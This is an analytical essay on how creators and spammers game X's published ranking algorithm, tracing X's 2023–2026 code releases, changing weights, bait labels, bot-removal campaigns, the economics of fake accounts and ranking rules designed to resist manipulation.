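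People who have to guess a rule will sometimes guess wrong, which can harm the decision-maker as well as them. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) study this problem in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*. They start from the model by Hardt and colleagues, in which everyone sees the rule f, and replace this with people who have to estimate it. Someone who believes that the rule is f̂ changes their features to suit f̂, but the decision-maker still applies f. The price of opacity is the increase in the error rate that results:

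price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Comparing two error rates shows how secrecy affects accuracy: the rate when people respond to their estimate of the rule, and the rate when they know the rule. If the first is higher, secrecy has made the decisions less accurate.

In the school admissions example, strong students have at least 100 books at home and families will buy up to 49 more, so a published bar of 149 books admits every strong student and no one else. If the school keeps that bar secret and families think it is 130, those with 100 to 129 books buy enough to reach 130, those with 130 to 148 buy none, and the school rejects them all. If families think the bar is 160, those with 100 to 110 books give up, although they could have got in.

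Secrecy must reduce accuracy if wrong guesses about a rule change the results of more than twice as many people as the rule gets wrong when published. Let e be the rule's error rate when people know it, and let d be the share of all people whose result changes because they respond to a wrong estimate of it. With only two possible results, exactly one is correct for each of these people. The published rule gets at most e of them wrong, so the secret rule gets at least d − e wrong. Secrecy therefore adds at least d − 2e to the error rate, which is positive when d is more than twice e. If the published rule makes 5% errors and wrong guesses change 20% of results, secrecy adds at least 10 percentage points of error. Ghalme and colleagues prove a condition of essentially this form.

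The comparison favours publication in one respect, because it uses a rule designed for people who know it. If families had no idea that books mattered, the school could keep the bar at 100 and sort applicants perfectly, and no one would buy books they didn't read. Secrecy works best when people know nothing about the rule, but it can backfire when they know a little, as creators on large platforms usually do. The model doesn't account for platforms retraining their rankings on what creators do, which could correct for some of the creators' wrong guesses.

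### What X has disclosed

On 31 March 2023 Twitter released code for its feed and, in a separate file, weights that included 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like. It did not release the trained models or the data. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) describes the release as heavily redacted. It also points out that researchers would need data for an audit, and that Twitter had just raised the price of that data to $500,000 a year.

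Elon Musk, X's owner, promised on 10 January 2026 to publish the rebuilt system within a week and to update it every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The code appeared on 20 January without the live weights. Researchers told Engadget that the code lacked the kind of transparency that would help anyone understand how X works (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026).

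On 15 May X added a sample pipeline that people could run, along with components for understanding content, choosing ads and finding candidate posts. The weights were still missing. In *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, Roberg (2026) found more than sixty references to settings in a file that X hadn't included.

In mid-July Musk promised to publish all of X's code "without exception" after a security review, and to invite outsiders to check that it matched the live system (TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026)). The 13 August release went much further than the earlier ones. It made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, and it included the live weights. X also began testing a page where users can see whether it has applied labels that limit the visibility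 of their account or posts. It said it wanted people to be able to judge "whether the system is fair" (Hutchinson's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026)).

X did not publish everything. In the code for detecting coordinated reply spam, Onyx Digital Intelligence found a note explaining that X had left out the language model's instructions "to reduce gameability". X did publish the surrounding code, including the conditions under which the check skips a reply.

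X kept updating the repository through the autumn. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (2026), a thread by the X user ThePeterMick, describes an early December release that changed 211 files. ThePeterMick reads each release with help from the AI model Claude. The later weights and labels discussed below come only from this reading, so they are less certain than the August weights, which several sources report.

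### The posting advice that followed

Within days of the January release, PiunikaWeb advised readers to leave hooks that make people want to reply, and to be slightly contrarian. It described the weights as hidden but also quoted 13.5 for a reply, 0.5 for a like and 75 for a reply that the author answers, which match the 2023 weights. Nobody could have confirmed them from the January code, and by August the published reply weight was 5. PiunikaWeb also repeated a user's claim that bookmarks act as huge multipliers, but by ThePeterMick's reading they have a weight of zero.

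On the day of the August release, Malk, in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, told people to stop optimising for likes because a shared link was worth 40 times as much. He also said a single report could destroy a post, the same mistake that led X's engineers to add their clarifying note the next day. Two weeks later, in *X Opens Algorithm*, Houghton (2026) advised musicians to end posts with a question and to get their most committed fans to comment within 15 minutes.

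Houghton also warned that X penalises posts with links to other sites. The August weights give a small positive value to the chance that a viewer follows such a link, so the warning doesn't come from the published formula. Links could still lower a post's score by reducing other reactions. Publishing the formula seems to have added to the hearsay rather than replaced it.

The advice shows that people look for tactics in whatever a platform publishes. It doesn't show how many creators followed it or whether their posts did better. Some of it, such as uploading short performance videos, could also lead to better posts.

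### Why raw weights mislead

The reply weight fell by 63%, from 13.5 to 5, but a bonus for people who follow each other raises the weight of their replies to 20. A different model also now predicts how likely a reply is. If it gives higher probabilities than the old one, replies could add more to a typical score than the new weight suggests.

The change in the penalty for "not interested" is even more confusing, because the penalty grew but shrank relative to the weight for a like. ThePeterMick's figures show it growing from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in early December. Over the same period the weight for a like rose by a larger percentage, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the growing penalty alone doesn't show that X was becoming tougher on unwanted posts.

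| | August | Early December |
|---|---|---|
| Weight for "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Weight for a like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Weight for a copied link | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" penalty measured in likes | 86.4 | 78.7 |
| "Not interested" penalty measured in copied links | 2.16 | 2.79 |

Since the weights multiply probabilities, the fourth row means that a 0.1% chance of "not interested" cancelled an 8.64% chance of a like in August and a 7.87% chance in December. The penalty grew by 29%, but the weight for a like grew by 42%, so a post that relies on likes can now offset a slightly higher chance of "not interested", while one that relies on copied links can offset only a lower chance.

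Malk's advice also went out of date. A copied link had 40 times the weight of a like in August but about 28 times in December, because the weight of a like had risen while the weight of a copied link stayed the same.

### Labels for posts that fish for reactions

On 19 November, according to ThePeterMick, X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, but left them switched off. The share label covers copied links and direct messages. Since the early December release, the system has looked up these labels for the top 200 posts it could show a viewer. X says of the reply label, "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post".

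In the earlier comparison of posts A and B, B's score of 0.1104 included 0.2 from predicted replies. If X labelled B as reply bait and removed those points, B's score would drop to −0.0896, well below A's 0.0336.

| Measure | Status in early December, by ThePeterMick's reading |
|---|---|
| Looking up labels for reply, share and click bait | Active |
| Removing points from posts with those labels | Not confirmed, because the last switch isn't public |
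| Labels for rapid, AI-written or gibberish replies | Active |
| A 70% cut for some strangers' posts with unusual patterns of engagement | Switched off |
| Showing only one copy of an image that several accounts post | Switched off |

The public code doesn't show whether the penalty for bait is active. ThePeterMick suspects it is, since there would be little reason to look up 200 labels and then ignore them. That is a reasonable guess, but companies often test what a new check would catch before letting it affect anyone.

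### Whether publication caused more gaming

X added the bait labels about three months after it published the weights. This timing is consistent with publication having led to more bait, but there are several other explanations.

X was already dealing with bait in July, when it was using its AI system Grok to remove accounts from its revenue-sharing programme for soliciting engagement (Hutchinson, 2026, *X updates its engagement bait detection*). PiunikaWeb's advice to seek replies had appeared six months earlier. The new labels might also reflect better detection rather than more bait. Outsiders know about them only because X publishes its code, so another platform could have added the same labels unnoticed.

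X made other changes at about the same time. In July it changed its reply predictor to cut down on ragebait, according to the Nikita Bier post that 404 Media quoted. In September it replaced its revenue-sharing programme with rewards for original content. Either change could have altered what creators posted, whether or not they had seen the weights.

If the August release had any effect on reply bait, it should have discouraged it. Anyone who had relied on the 2023 figures thought a reply had 27 times the weight of a like, and learned from the release that the ratio was 10 for most replies.

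Copied links would make a better test, because Li and Gao's predictions for the 2023 formula don't include them and few people would have guessed a weight of 20. Researchers could count the posts that ask readers to copy a link, before and after 13 August, on X and on a platform that published nothing, such as Threads. If, for example, such posts rose from 2 to 10 per 100,000 on X and from 2 to 4 on Threads, publication might explain the extra increase of 6 per 100,000 on X. That estimate would be too low if people who learned the trick on X also tried it on Threads, and too high if something else at X had encouraged sharing.

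### What scrutiny has gained

Narayanan argues that the risk of gaming is not, in principle, a reason against transparency, because platforms can detect gaming and design rankings that resist it. He added that this would be difficult for Twitter because it had let go of so many engineers. These defences also cost money and produce errors, so a platform still has to compare the harm from a disclosure with its benefits.

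The 2023 release had some clear benefits. Messing writes that readers found Twitter was tracking how its experiments affected posts by Musk and by prominent Democrats and Republicans. Twitter then deleted that code. Readers also learned that Twitter doubled or quadrupled the scores of paying subscribers' posts, which it hadn't clearly announced. The code also disproved a rumour that Twitter was demoting tweets about Ukraine. Messing found that the relevant lines applied only to Spaces, Twitter's live audio feature.

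In 2026 Onyx Digital Intelligence found that the check for coordinated reply spam skips accounts with a grey badge, which X gives to governments and officials. Citizens have good reason to ask why officials' accounts should be exempt, but publishing the full list of exemptions also shows spammers which accounts the check skips. Messing had made a similar point about 2023, when the names of some safety labels might have given scammers hints.

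Scrutiny has been weaker on whether X runs the code it published. Onyx Digital Intelligence notes that nobody outside X can confirm this without the full model. Musk's promised outside review would help if it covered the weights and switches as well as the code.

Theory doesn't settle how much harm the extra gaming does. In the clickbait model by Immorlica and colleagues, publication would raise quality by making tricks easier, but leave users worse off overall. The model by Kleinberg and Raghavan suggests that if the easiest way to raise a score is to make a better item, publishing the formula encourages creators to do so, and keeping it secret gives up that incentive. Publishing a formula that rewards easy tricks risks more harm.

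On this evidence, platforms have the most reason to keep the details of spam detection secret, because spammers would gain the most from seeing them. The case for secrecy is weakest for aims and signals, which creators mostly guess anyway, and less clear for weights. Publishing weights probably helps some people choose better tricks, but it also helps small creators catch up with large operators, and a platform can keep changing the weights afterwards, as X has done.

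### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires some disclosure, but much less than X published in August. Article 27 requires platforms to include in their terms a plain-language explanation of the main parameters of their recommender systems. The explanation must cover the most important criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have to change those parameters. Article 38 also requires very large platforms, including X, to offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling the user.

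Other duties concern moderation. Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a post for breaking its rules, including by demoting it, must give the user a statement of reasons. The article exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which includes much ordinary spam. Article 15 requires platforms to publish reports describing their automated moderation, with indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. Error rates would let the public judge a spam detector without showing spammers how it works.

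Regulators can see more than the public can. Article 40 lets them ask very large platforms to explain the design and logic of their recommender systems, and it gives approved researchers access to data. A platform can ask for changes to a researcher's request if granting it would create significant security vulnerabilities.

Onyx Digital Intelligence concludes that none of these articles requires a platform to publish prompts, model weights or source code, so X broke no transparency duty by withholding its spam instructions. The blog notes that this is a lay reading. Article 27 doesn't appear to require platforms to publish the numbers in the scoring formula either. A platform could probably comply by explaining that copied links count heavily because they are rare and suggest strong interest. That explanation would mislead fewer people than the figures 20 and 0.5 alone.

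## Detection, penalties and counter-adaptation

Keeping a detector's details secret slows spammers down, but they can still see which of their accounts survive. The platform can also study the accounts it missed, so each side's best move depends on the other's last one. If most fake accounts react to a post within the same minute, the platform should look for shared timing. Spammers then have a reason to spread out their reactions. If they do, the check catches fewer fake accounts but just as many real fans who happen to act together. Spreading out the reactions is an example of counter-adaptation, a change in gaming made in response to a change in a platform's rules, detection or penalties.

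### A filter that stopped working

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled this contest as a game between an email filter and a spammer. A standard filter of the time gave each message a score:

L = log [P(spam) / P(honest)] + Σ log [P(x_i | spam) / P(x_i | honest)]

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. The filter then checks each feature x_i, such as whether the message contains a certain word. It raises the score if the feature is more common in spam and lowers it if the feature is more common in honest mail. It blocks any message that scores above a threshold. The spammer looks for the cheapest changes that bring the score down to the threshold, and makes them if they cost less than delivery is worth.

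In the experiments, the spammer gained 20 from delivery and lost 1 for each added word. Suppose a message scores 6 above the threshold and each well-chosen word lowers the score by 0.5. Twelve words get the message through, for a net gain of 8. A message that scores 11 above the threshold would need 22 words, so the spammer gives up on it.

Dalvi and colleagues used 2,412 honest messages and 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list. The table shows their results when blocking an honest message counts as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

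| Filter and messages | Spam missed, of 481 | Honest messages blocked, of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard filter, original spam | 94 | 2 |
| Standard filter, spam with added words | 481 | 2 |
| Filter that expects added words | 93 | 0 |
| Standard filter, spam with synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Filter that expects synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The standard filter caught 80% of the original spam, but after the spammer added words, the unchanged filter caught none of it. A test on past data uses messages from people who weren't yet responding to the filter, so it overstates how well the filter will do once they respond. Platforms' records also list undetected fake accounts as honest, so a new detector that misses them is counted as correct.

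The filters built to account for the changes did much better, but only because the researchers gave them the spammer's exact strategy and costs. The researchers also assumed that the spammer knew the filter perfectly, which Lowd and Meek call unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. But Lowd and Meek also developed efficient ways to learn enough about an unknown filter of a simple kind to attack it, and these worked on real spam data.

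Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter keep taking turns. The spammer added words typical of honest mail, and the filter learned that these words now often appeared in spam. The spammer then switched to other words until the filter again associated the old ones with honest mail, and went back to them. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels, but it stayed well above that of a filter that didn't adapt to the spammer's changes. The cycle was probably this simple partly because the simulation only allowed the spammer to add words.

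*Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) reports that filters for web and email spam tend to get worse as spammers change tactics, and that collecting and labelling new examples is expensive. It proposes a group of classifiers that can detect when their performance may be slipping and retrain themselves. On data from blogs, this approach significantly reduced the amount of retraining.

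### What detectors look for

Most clues to fake engagement concern timing, targets, account history or text, and honest people can produce all of them:

| Clue | Possible sign of fake engagement | Honest behaviour that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Shared timing | Hundreds of accounts react within seconds | Fans respond to a new release |
| Shared targets | The same accounts keep liking the same obscure posts | Members of a small club support one another |
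| Account history | An account does little except like and follow | Someone reads a lot and rarely posts |
| Text | Many replies use nearly the same words | People repeat a slogan or a joke |

Because each clue is weak alone, a detector usually has to combine several. X's notices to suspended users, which give some idea of what it counts against an account, mention "aggressive and random" liking or reposting and "indiscriminate following", according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Early in 2026 X announced better detection of automation. Nikita Bier, then its head of product, warned that X would probably suspend any account operated without a human tapping on the screen, along with associated accounts (quoted in Social Media Today).

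Language models make text a weaker clue that accounts are coordinated, since they can word every reply differently. Shared targets are harder to hide, because a customer who pays for a thousand likes wants them all on the same post. To disguise this, an operator can have the accounts like unrelated posts too, but that takes time and leaves less activity to sell.

### Honest accounts caught by mistake

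A detector with a low error rate can still flag many honest people, because honest accounts usually far outnumber fakes. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, 2% of them fake, and its detector flags 90% of the fakes and 1% of the honest accounts. It would flag 18,000 fakes and 9,800 honest accounts.

| | Fake | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Flagged accounts | 18,000 | 9,800 |

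Thirty-five percent of the flagged accounts are honest. To cut that share to 5% while catching 18,000 fakes, the detector would have to flag no more than about one in a thousand honest accounts.

As the platform removes fakes, honest accounts make up a larger share of those it flags. If it removes the 18,000 fakes, reinstates the honest accounts and runs the detector again with the same error rates, it flags 1,800 fakes and 9,800 honest accounts, so 84% of the flagged accounts are honest. The real figure would probably be higher, since the detector has already missed the remaining fakes once. At some point, trying to remove more fakes does more harm than good, so a sensible platform will tolerate some abuse.

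Suspension also harms an honest creator far more than a spammer, who may be able to replace a fake account for less than a dollar. A creator can lose an audience that took years to build. PiunikaWeb reports that a user with 249,000 followers had been locked out of X for more than four months, and that others complained of X rejecting their appeals within seconds.

Those complaints came during a wave of suspensions in March 2026. Bier said that a bug in a new spam filter had wrongly flagged some accounts for about 12 hours and that X had reinstated 99% of them. That figure covers only the accounts that X recognised as victims of the bug, so it isn't an error rate for the whole wave. In May, ordinary users again reported that X was blocking them for automated activity, and one thought that this was happening to very active accounts (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

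A platform can reduce the harm from mistakes by choosing a milder penalty. *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes one that X introduced in October. When an account looks automated, X asks its user to submit a selfie video or use the phone's face or fingerprint recognition, and it plans to accept a wave at the camera as well. An honest user loses a few seconds instead of the account, though some will object to giving X a video of their face. The check doesn't stop people paid to game the rankings, because they are human, and passing it doesn't prove that someone runs only one account. According to the reading of X's code in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, X has also narrowed some automatic spam labels so that they don't apply to people who answer replies to their own posts or comments.

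### When a fake account pays for itself

For operators who want money, the important question is whether an account lasts long enough to earn back what it cost. Suppose that an account costs c to set up, earns r a day after running costs, and has a chance p of removal each day. If it still earns on the day of its removal, it lasts 1/p days on average, and the expected profit is

profit = r/p − c

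The operator breaks even when the daily chance of an account being removed equals its daily earnings divided by its cost (p = r/c). Suppose an account costs $0.50 and earns $0.10 a day. It has to last five days to recover its cost, so a 20% daily chance of removal eliminates the profit. If the platform removes only 10% of accounts each day, the average account lasts ten days and earns $1.00, twice what the operator paid for it.

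| Change | Cost | Earnings per day | Break-even chance of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $0.50 | $0.10 | 20% |
| Accounts cost half as much | $0.25 | $0.10 | 40% |
| Earnings fall by half | $0.50 | $0.05 | 10% |
| Each account needs $0.30 of human help to pass a check | $0.80 | $0.10 | 12.5% |
| Cheaper text saves $0.04 a day | $0.50 | $0.14 | 28% |

If accounts become half as expensive, the platform has to remove them twice as fast to have the same effect. To do so, it may have to act on weaker evidence and flag more honest people. The platform can avoid this by cutting what accounts earn or making them more expensive.

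Cheap language models mainly affect the last row of the table. They make replies cheaper to write and, by varying the wording, may make them less likely to be removed. They don't directly lower the price of phone numbers or old accounts. Platforms also benefit from language models. X, for example, uses Grok to find posts that ask for engagement.

Many fake accounts don't need to write anything. OECD's *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, reports that X found a network of about 200,000 suspected Chinese bot accounts in August 2026. Only about 200, or 0.1%, used AI-generated content, which criticised data centres and sought to influence American energy policy. The break-even calculation doesn't apply to such a campaign if a sponsor pays for influence and doesn't expect the accounts to earn anything.

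The calculation also assumes steady income, but some spammers have to build an audience before they earn anything. If that takes 30 days, a 5% daily chance of removal leaves only 21% of the accounts when income begins. Early detection therefore hurts these schemes much more than ones that earn money from the first day.

X has tried to cut spammers' income too. In January 2026 it withdrew access from apps that rewarded people for posting, including Kaito, which then closed its reward programme (BeInCrypto). In March Bier signalled that spam on X would start losing money within 30 days. At least some spam evidently stayed profitable, because X was still finding tens of thousands of accounts run for profit in July.

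### Rules against bait and machine-made posts

Facebook began penalizing engagement bait in December 2017. More than eight years later, ByteByteGo's *How to Fight Clickbait* says that demoting such posts after ranking them hasn't eliminated the problem on social media, because accounts find ways around the rules. That judgment covers platforms in general and doesn't measure the effect of Facebook's penalties, which could have reduced bait without eliminating it.

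On 16 July 2026 Bier announced that X would remove creators from its revenue-sharing programme if they solicited engagement three or more times, for example by promising to follow everyone who replied. X would also refer their accounts for possible suspension. Publishing a fixed limit warns honest creators, but it also lets others solicit engagement twice without being removed. Bier gave no figures for how many creators X had removed or how common such posts were. X replaced the whole programme less than eight weeks later, so any lasting effect would be hard to isolate.

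The same announcement also addressed an earlier counter-adaptation. X had started to favour original creators in April, and people were adding watermarks, introductions and other edits to posts they had copied. Hutchinson reports Bier as saying that X would now credit the paid views of such copies to the original uploader, who would earn the money instead of the copier, and that X had detected 1.5 million stolen posts in that payment cycle.

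Other platforms have introduced rules for machine-made content. Gupta (2026), in *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule*, lists these measures:

| Platform | Measure in 2026 |
|---|---|
| YouTube | Closed 16 channels with 35 million subscribers in total for mass-produced videos |
| Meta | Began labelling ads made or edited with AI on 1 June |
| Google | Added a panel on 9 July that explains how an ad was made |
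| LinkedIn | Added a button on 30 July for reporting posts that seem to be "AI slop" |
| Snapchat | Stopped recommending fully AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed on 1 August |
| TikTok | Requires labels on realistic AI-generated images and sound |
| Reddit | Leaves the matter to each community's moderators |

The details don't support Gupta's conclusion that all seven platforms penalise content made without human involvement. Only Snapchat's and YouTube's measures clearly stop people from seeing such content. Meta's and Google's apply to ads, and Reddit has no general rule. The article also relies on a source with an interest in the rules being strict, the head of a company that connects brands with human video makers.

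A rule against fully automated content gives creators a reason to add a little human work. That executive already advises brands to put a real person on camera. This will improve some videos, but in others the presenter will read a script that nobody checked. Gupta gives no evidence yet of how creators have responded or whether viewers see less machine-made content.

### X's campaign against automated replies

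X's campaign against reply bots in 2026 is the best-documented case because Bier described much of it publicly. On 23 February X stopped developers from using its official programming interface to post automated replies, unless the author of the original post had mentioned or quoted their account (PiunikaWeb (2026)). X doesn't have to guess which accounts are bots to apply this rule, so it should produce few false positives, but it covers only software that uses the official interface.

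A wave of suspensions followed in early April. According to *X may continue its ban wave* (2026), Bier said that X was suspending as many as 208 bots a minute. At that rate, X would have suspended about 300,000 in a day.

In late July, Bier posted updates for about 24 hours on another operation, in which X removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply automatically. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* quotes Bier as saying that most were posting commentary about AI to build an audience, hoping that AI companies would then pay them for promotion. Bier said that X had contained the attack and that feeds would improve within 6 to 12 hours. One user who received a spam notice asked for a review and was reinstated about 12 hours later. Another user, quoted in The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users*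 (2026), still saw so many automated replies that it felt as if millions of such accounts remained.

Bier also said that 99.99% of spam on X was economically motivated. A month later X found the network of 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, whose apparent purpose was political. That was almost five times as many accounts as X had just removed. Bier's percentage looks too high, though it may have referred to posts rather than accounts.

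Bier said one spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months. He said some spammers had begun using X's Grok to write replies, a method X had blocked the day before. According to Bier, X now responded to new methods in 12 to 18 hours, while the same problem would have lasted for months under Twitter.

If this is true, it greatly changes what a new method is worth. For example, a hypothetical operator with 1,000 accounts that each earn $0.10 a day would make $6,000 from a method that lasts 60 days, but $75 from one that lasts 18 hours. If X also removes the accounts, replacing them at $0.50 each would cost $500. The spammer who kept going through 40 changes must therefore have spent very little on adapting, earned much more than this, or kept many of the accounts each time.

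In late August, X opened a programming interface that lets businesses run their own chatbots for customers (Hutchinson (2026), in *X launches API for business chatbot accounts*). Its detectors now have to distinguish approved bots from unapproved ones, as well as bots from people.

### Reporting a rival

Penalties give people a way to harm competitors. If reports lower a post's position, a group can agree to report a rival's posts even when those posts break no rules. According to X, a report mainly affects recommendations to people similar to the reporter, so coordinated reporting should do little damage to a post's ranking.

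The effect of mass reporting depends on which viewers the model treats as similar to the people who report. Suppose that 100,000 people see a creator's posts in their home feeds and 10 of them report each post, a rate of 0.01%. At X's August weight of −234, this subtracts 0.0234 from the score. Then 100 rivals who follow the creator start reporting every post, and the rate rises to 0.11%. If the model applied that rate to everyone, the penalty would be 0.2574, about five times what a 10% chance of a like adds. But if the model predicts reports only from people like the rivals, other viewers' feeds barely change.

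X's argument is therefore sound if the model separates the rivals from the creator's audience, which could be difficult when the two groups share interests. Supporters of two chess teachers may follow the same players and like the same posts, so the people most similar to a hostile group could be the ones the creator most wants to reach. X's explanation describes what the system should do, but it isn't a test of what happens when people attack it.

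The creator imkingginger claims to have suffered this kind of lasting damage without any organised campaign. In *Does the new X Algorithm Discourage Debate in the Public Square?*, imkingginger argues that blocks and mutes after one unpopular post reduce the reach of everything the account posts later. The evidence is an AI's analysis of X's code and the creator's own posting history. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is weak because we can't tell from one account's history whether reach fell because of the blocks or because later posts were less interesting.

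Reports may also matter outside the ranking formula, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns, and a mistaken suspension would do more harm than a lower score. People could similarly misuse LinkedIn's new button against rivals who write everything themselves. A platform can limit the damage by treating reports as a reason to review a post, and by giving less weight to reports from people who have usually been wrong.

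If a platform punishes any creator whose posts attract fake likes, a rival can buy fake likes for those posts to get the creator penalized. The platform can avoid punishing innocent people by ignoring the fake likes, but then a creator who buys them risks only the money spent. Strong penalties are safer when the platform has evidence of who paid.

### Whether abuse is growing

Spammers and X both seem to be working harder. Spammers change methods every few days, and within a year X has gone from rules on automated replies to mass suspensions and then to checks on whether users are human. But effort can escalate while the amount of abuse stays the same. In the game by Dalvi and colleagues, the spammer's words keep changing while the filter's results alternate between the same two levels.

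X's removal counts don't reveal a trend, because they don't all cover the same kinds of activity. Twitter suspended 70 million accounts in May and June 2018, according to Morris (2018), but that figure includes trolls and impersonators as well as bots. The 42,000 suspended in July 2026 were for a single kind of automated reply. At April's peak rate, X would have suspended that many in under three and a half hours.

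Hutchinson mentions various reports that X's bot problem has worsened since Elon Musk took over the company. The discovery of a large network in August and the new checks in October show that the July campaign didn't end the problem, but not whether automated replies became as common again as they had been before the campaign.

Evidence from other platforms suggests that enforcement reduces gaming only temporarily. Affiliate spam gradually returned to Google's results between updates, and Facebook groups that traded in Amazon reviews soon reappeared after Facebook deleted them. Closing Kaito's reward programme seems to have had a more lasting effect because the payments stopped, but other spammers on X soon sought money from AI companies.

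X could measure what its campaigns achieve by having people check a random sample of the replies users see each month. If automated accounts wrote 6% of those replies in June, 3% in August and 6% again in December, the July campaign worked for a few months at most. If the share were still 3% in December, the reduction would have lasted despite the changes in method.

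## Ranking rules that are harder to game

Removing fake accounts doesn't remove the reason for making them. A platform can also change the ranking rule so that the same effort gains less. Manipulation resistance is a limit on how far someone with a given budget of money, accounts or ratings can move a ranking.

Suppose a shop ranks products by average rating and a seller can buy ten fake five-star ratings. A product with 100 real ratings that average 3 stars rises to 3.18, while a product with only five real ratings and the same average rises to 4.33. The rule resists this manipulation fairly well for established products and badly for new ones, so calling a ranking "resistant" means little without specifying the manipulator's budget and the situation.

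A ranking that resists manipulation isn't necessarily accurate, so a useful rule also has to learn from honest people. Random order gave the coordinated accounts in the CoSimRec simulation nothing to influence, but it wouldn't help anyone find a good film. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) makes the same point about a recommender that throws away all its ratings.

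A detector helps only against accounts it recognises, whereas a resistant rule limits what unrecognised accounts can do. *Anduin* (2026) proves such a limit for a marketplace where AI agents buy services. A provider who spends m dollars on faking a reputation can raise its rating by at most m, however many accounts the money passes through. The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already trusts. An attack can still be profitable under this limit, since $500 of faked reputation may bring in $5,000 of business.

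Some ranking rules are much harder to manipulate than others that do the same job. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* shows that nearest-neighbour methods, which predict a person's taste from the most similar users, are highly susceptible to manipulation, and it introduces alternatives that are relatively robust.

### Requiring replies before likes count fully

In a weighted sum, enough likes can make up for a lack of replies. Li and Gao propose a gate that shrinks a post's score unless the model also predicts enough replies and quotes, which take more thought than a tap:

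S_gate = S × σ((S_slow − θ) / s)

S is the ordinary weighted sum, and S_slow is the part of it that comes from replies and quotes. θ is the threshold, and s sets how gradually the gate opens. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when S_slow is at the threshold.

The example below uses X's August weights for likes and replies, with invented settings of θ = 0.1 and s = 0.05. The two posts have the same weighted sum, but the gate puts D well ahead.

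| | Post C | Post D |
|---|---|---|
| Points from likes | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Points from replies | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Weighted sum | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gate | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Gated score | 0.04 | 0.09 |

To test the gate, Li and Gao rebuilt a simplified version of Twitter's 2023 ranker and trained it on tweets about the 2024 US election. They then simulated the spread of 2,500 tweets that linked to low-credibility sites and 2,500 that linked to mainstream outlets. Replies make up less of the response to low-credibility tweets (33.0%) than to mainstream ones (46.4%), so the gate held back more of the low-credibility tweets. Their share of all exposure fell by 5% with θ = 1 and by 8.1% with θ = 2. These are relative changes, so a share of 20% would fall to 19% or 18.4%.

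Changing the weights did much less than the gate. Of 2,083 sets of weights, 74.3% widened the gap in exposure between low-credibility and mainstream tweets, and only 1% achieved at least half of the gate's reduction. Setting the weights of likes and reposts to zero achieved 6.9% of that reduction. The best set achieved 74.6% of it, but ranked on quotes alone, which would produce a very different feed.

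Gated scoring narrowed the gap in all 46 robustness checks, which varied factors such as the ranker's design, the amount of training data and which reactions counted as thoughtful. The result therefore doesn't depend on one modelling choice. But none of the checks let creators respond to the new rule, so they only show how the gate sorts posts that people wrote for the old one.

The gate is also a fairly mild change, which left the top 10% of tweets the same and mostly reordered the middle of the ranking. It doesn't pick out false claims. Among 400 tweets whose claims a language model rated, the gate demoted the misleading ones slightly less than the rest.

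The rule also penalizes posts that people like or share without having anything to say, such as a photograph or a flood warning. In the simulation, 47.3% of mainstream tweets lost more than half their score, compared with 63.4% of low-credibility ones.

Li and Gao expect the gate to be harder to manipulate than a sum, because replies take much more effort to mass-produce than likes. In an hour, one person might write 60 replies by hand or tap "like" 1,200 times. A language model removes most of that difference, and the 42,000 accounts that X removed in July were already using chatbots to reply automatically. The operator still has to pay for accounts, but an account that replies needn't be more expensive than one that likes. Fake replies must also change what the model predicts, but fake likes face the same obstacle under the ordinary sum.

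Provoking real people may be an even easier way to get past the gate. In the earlier comparison, the provocative post B scored about three times as high as post A. With the settings above, the gate would raise that ratio to nearly eleven. An angry reply takes effort too, so effort alone is a poor sign that a post was worth reading. Separating provocative posts from those worth reading would require something like X's labels for reply bait.

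### Making raters earn their influence

Another approach is to let an account change recommendations only as far as its past ratings have proved useful. When Resnick and Sami described their influence limiter, people were already selling votes on the original Digg in a side market. Their method gives every new rater a tiny amount of influence and increases it when the rater's opinions turn out to help, without trying to work out which raters are fake.

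The limiter keeps a separate record, for each person who receives recommendations, of how raters change that person's predictions. If the person later rates an item, the system can calculate whether each change made the prediction for that item more or less accurate. The harm a rater does can never exceed the good it has already done plus an allowance of c/n.

A recommender is (n, c)-robust if an attacker with up to n fake identities can't do more than c in total damage. Damage is the extra prediction error that the attacker's ratings cause immediately, summed over all items. Each fake identity can do at most c/n in net damage, so n of them can do at most c.

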